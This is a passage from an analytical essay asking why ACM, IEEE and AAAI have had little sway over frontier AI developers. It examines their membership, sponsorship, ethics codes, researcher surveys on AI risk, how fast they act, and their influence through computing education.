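Indirect evidence suggests that membership is low. In the survey for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) found that 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. None of the 24 researchers on the report's panel listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer, although two of the 15 additional contributors worked at Google. *Developing Tools and Resources For Those in Practice*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that many younger software practitioners think of ACM as a body for researchers and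 professors, but calls this stereotype incorrect. ACM has a 100-member advisory community of engineers and other practitioners, but consults it mainly about ACM's own products and services.

Staff at frontier developers act together when they care about an issue. Almost as many of them signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI as belonged to ACM's AI group worldwide in 2024.

However, a society's rules can affect people who never join. Only a minority of American doctors belong to the American Medical Association, yet North Carolina's medical board used the association's rule on executions to threaten the licence of any doctor in the state who took part in one. Recruiting more AI staff would mostly bring in engineers, who don't decide when to release a model. Low membership probably helps explain why the societies know little about how frontier developers make decisions, but it explains much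 less about why their rules lack force.

### Money, sponsors and volunteers

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, edited ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, from 2008 to 2017 (*Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*). He has since criticised ACM's ties to technology companies in the magazine. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* (2022), he argued that businesses that harvest personal data to sell advertising are legal but unethical, and that he had seen practically no serious discussion within ACM of its relationship with them. His main example was the Turing Award, whose $1 million prize Google funds.

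Nominators for ACM's other awards must now attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has never violated the code of ethics. Vardi also asked how this should apply to leaders of technology companies, since they share responsibility for what those companies do.

He allowed one exception to his criticism. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, another senior researcher on the team. In response, the volunteers who ran a single ACM conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), suspended Google's large sponsorship of their 2021 meeting.

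The societies' accounts, as far as they go, don't show the large sums from AI companies that would be expected if dependence on those companies kept the societies quiet. IEEE received $387,308 in contributions in 2024, about 0.06 per cent of its revenue, while program services brought in $629.5 million, according to Impala. Google's prize money equals about 1 per cent of ACM's annual revenue, and it goes to the winners. But the program services figure includes subscriptions and conference fees without a breakdown of who paid them, so the accounts can't rule out a wider dependence on technology companies.

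Personal ties are easier to find. CEO Update's *Computing society elects all-female leadership team* notes that ACM's secretary/treasurer in 2016 was a director at Google. According to ACM, its new chief executive spent more than 30 years at Oracle. People with such careers may sympathise with companies, though they also know how companies work.

Dependence on AI money does not easily explain the conduct of the parts of the societies that have few industry ties. Few members of ACM's ethics committee come from industry, yet the committee has not published guidance on releasing frontier models. IEEE ended its support for engineers in disputes with employers in the late 1990s, long before frontier developers existed. Caution about employers in general fits this record better.

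Vardi suggests another cause that would be easier to fix. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, he complains that nobody coordinates ACM's work on social responsibility, which is scattered among its policy committees, its code of ethics and outside partnerships. He wants a central body within ACM to lead this work.

### Vardi's criticism of technology workers

In 2019 Vardi argued that if society found the surveillance business model offensive, the remedy was law "rather than an ethics outrage". In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2024), he still wants laws but thinks computing also has an ethics crisis. He asks whether it is ethical to work for a large technology company and answers that it depends. It troubles him that most of these companies' employees do not seem to ask. For example, some Uber staff knew about misconduct under former chief executive Travis Kalanick and stayed.

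For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All those at frontier companies said that people at work regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and that their employers encouraged this. Academics discussed the subject much less. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

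Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to accept. Even so, the interviews do not fit Vardi's description of workers who avoid hard questions. They suggest a different problem, that people can discuss a danger openly at work and keep building the thing that worries them. Reflection alone has not slowed these companies much, which makes Vardi's 2019 position look stronger than he now allows.

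ACM's own magazine published Vardi's columns, so its sponsors have evidently not silenced him. But acting on his criticism would be much harder for ACM than publishing it.

### Whether computing is a profession

Sociologists use the word "profession" more narrowly than everyday speech does, where it can mean any skilled occupation. Eliot Freidson, in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), distinguished three ways of controlling work. Consumers control it in a market and managers control it in a bureaucracy, but under professionalism members of the occupation decide who may do the work and how. Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described occupations as competing for "jurisdiction", a recognised claim to deal with a certain kind of problem. They defend these claims with abstract knowledge that their rivals lack.

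By Freidson's test, managers and customers control most work at an AI developer. Abbott's theory suggests a more specific weakness, which is that the computing societies have hardly competed for the role of judging whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Companies, government agencies and independent evaluators all claim that role.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) applies a similar comparison to AI ethics. At least 84 initiatives had by then published principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubts that they will work as well in AI. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, while AI developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders.

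Doctors can also draw on a long record of argued cases. The American Medical Association first published its code in 1847 and has since added detailed opinions on particular practices, whereas Mittelstadt finds the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical. Hospitals have ethics committees and other tested ways of turning principles into decisions. Licensing boards and malpractice law deal with doctors who ignore the rules.

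Mittelstadt adds that words such as "fairness" can hide disagreement, because people may endorse them while wanting incompatible things. Unlike doctors, who often see the results of their decisions, developers may never learn whom a system has harmed. Both problems affect ACM's instruction to "avoid harm".

If the lack of a true profession were the main cause, the societies should have had little power over software long before frontier AI, and the failed licensing exam suggests that they had little. Other occupations without a profession's features should also have failed to restrain themselves, but the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA are a strong counterexample. They restrained themselves even though they had no clients and needed no licence, apparently because the backing of federal funders made up for the missing features.

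Mittelstadt partly accepts this in his proposed remedies. He would license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. He would also shift attention from the ethics of individuals to the ethics of the organisations that employ them. He cites a meta-analysis in which codes had a discernible effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

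Almost anyone may write and sell software, so it is hard to name a privilege that programmers hold as members of a profession. They therefore have little to lose if they fail to serve the public. *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, published in Communications of the ACM, nevertheless treats computing as a profession with a social contract, under which society grants its members privileges because their work will benefit the public.

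Other defenders of principles argue that even a vague principle can change what a field considers normal. Respect for patients' autonomy, for example, helped replace the assumption that the doctor knows best. People also follow detailed rules more willingly when they already believe in the values behind them. These are reasonable arguments for using principles to support enforcement, but they don't show that principles can replace it.

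### Disagreement about the risk

A body that works by consensus will say little about a question that divides its members. If this explains why the societies have said little about frontier AI, surveys should show that members disagree about the policies a society might endorse.

AAAI's 2025 survey partly supports disagreement as an explanation, since most respondents opposed a pause and AAAI could hardly have called for one. But 82 per cent thought that the public should control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that private companies developed, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. AAAI does not appear to have campaigned for public control, and disagreement can't explain that, because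 support for this drastic policy was overwhelming.

Some of the answers now look mistaken. Three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60 per cent thought that human-like reasoning would require a system to be at least half "symbolic", meaning based on explicit rules and logic. When AAAI published the report in March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR put that task length at up to 27 hours.

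Other experts misjudged the pace too. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month. AAAI began a series of video discussions of its report in December 2025, starting with AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). It does not seem to have repeated its survey.

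AI experts still disagree about the danger, even though progress has sped up. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some estimates were very high. In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts typically rated the expected harm from AI risks as "substantial" but differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

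Some of the disagreement in that study was about who should be responsible for harm, a question more data would not settle. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts on risks and remedies would find no clear majority now, but that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Part of the dispute is about motives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that when prominent researchers called for a pause in 2023, critics accused some of them of trying to shut out competitors, or of ignoring harm that AI was already causing. ACM and AAAI have members on both sides. AAAI's panel called the split between the "ethics" and "safety" camps artificial, and 56 per cent of those who answered the question wanted the two to coordinate more. The published percentages suggest that only about 160 people, a third of the sample, answered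 it.

The best reply to this explanation is that people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still agree about procedure. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports that 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. These experts came from AI companies, universities and civil society, and were probably more interested in safety than a typical ACM member. But other groups gave similar answers. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, though they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. In AAAI's survey, 75 per cent agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 8 per cent disagreed.

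Disagreement is a good explanation for the societies' reluctance to endorse a pause or a fixed capability limit, but it does little to justify their not asking developers to publish their tests.

### Others act faster

ACM revised its code in 1992 and 2018, 26 years apart. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. At that pace, it would release more than a hundred models in 26 years. IEEE revised its code in 2017 and again in 2020, but even in three years OpenAI would release about 14 models.

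The comparison is a little unfair, since a duty to avoid harm doesn't go out of date with each new model. If slowness explained the societies' weak influence, their quicker documents should have had more effect than their slower ones. The societies can act quickly. IEEE restricted Huawei's staff within days in 2019, and ACM's policy committees published their principles for generative AI in June 2023, only three months after OpenAI announced GPT-4. But there is little sign that any developer changed course because of those principles.

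Companies, governments and employees have advantages besides speed. A developer can change its own release plans, and the Commerce Department can take a model off the market. The July letter was influential because of who signed it. *Measuring the Machine* notes that the 2023 letters were similar, since some of their main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. A society that could delay a release, even if it took months to act, would matter more than one that issued a statement the next morning.

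### The case for slow influence

All five explanations assume that the societies have failed. Some defenders of the societies would say this is the wrong measure, because professional bodies mostly influence people through education and discussion. Suppose an engineer insists on reporting a failed test because of a university course that a society helped design. The society's influence on that decision would not appear in any complaint, expulsion or policy statement.

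The societies can influence computing education in several ways. ACM has published model curricula since 1968, and its latest guidelines for computer science, written with the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI, include material on ethics and society. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also help write the criteria of ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees. ABET expects graduates to be able to make professional judgements based on legal and ethical principles. However, accreditation is voluntary, and some leading departments are not accredited.

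ACM's code has also spread beyond ACM's members. Wolf reports that the International Federation for Information Processing, whose members are largely national computing societies, has adopted it. Wolf's committee also planned to match the code to ACM's curriculum and run workshops for university research labs. The committee had spent a total of $22,815 on its listed projects, less than 0.03 per cent of ACM's annual revenue, though this excludes volunteers' time and the separate work of ACM's Education Board.

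The best example of a shared vocabulary is probably the model card, a short document that describes what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 at the ACM conference now called FAccT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish similar, often much longer, documents when they release a model. ACM provided the conference and published the paper, but most of the researchers worked at Google, and the idea might have spread just as well from another venue.

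Slow, diffuse influence could explain almost any outcome, so this view needs evidence that could have contradicted it. Universities adopt new curricula at different times, so researchers could compare students who graduated just before and just after a change to see whether the later group were more likely to report hazards at work. They could ask staff at frontier developers where they learned to test models and to disclose the results. They could also trace particular requirements from a society's documents into company policies, checking whether the companies had adopted them before the society published them.

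The available evidence gives only weak support. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues found no effect from showing students ACM's code, but it tested a short reading rather than a degree course. Three-quarters of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety chose education as a key strategy, though one respondent wrote, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs".

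Good ethics education may also fail to teach what frontier safety requires. *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing* warns that too much attention to harm could reduce ethics to risk management. Students might learn to think broadly about technology and society without learning how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

The more serious problem is that changes to degree courses take years to have an effect. A student who began a degree under the latest guidelines in 2024 would normally graduate in 2028 and might not run a large team until the late 2030s. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom already considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Training for people who already work at frontier developers would have an effect sooner, but the societies would first have to persuade them to attend.
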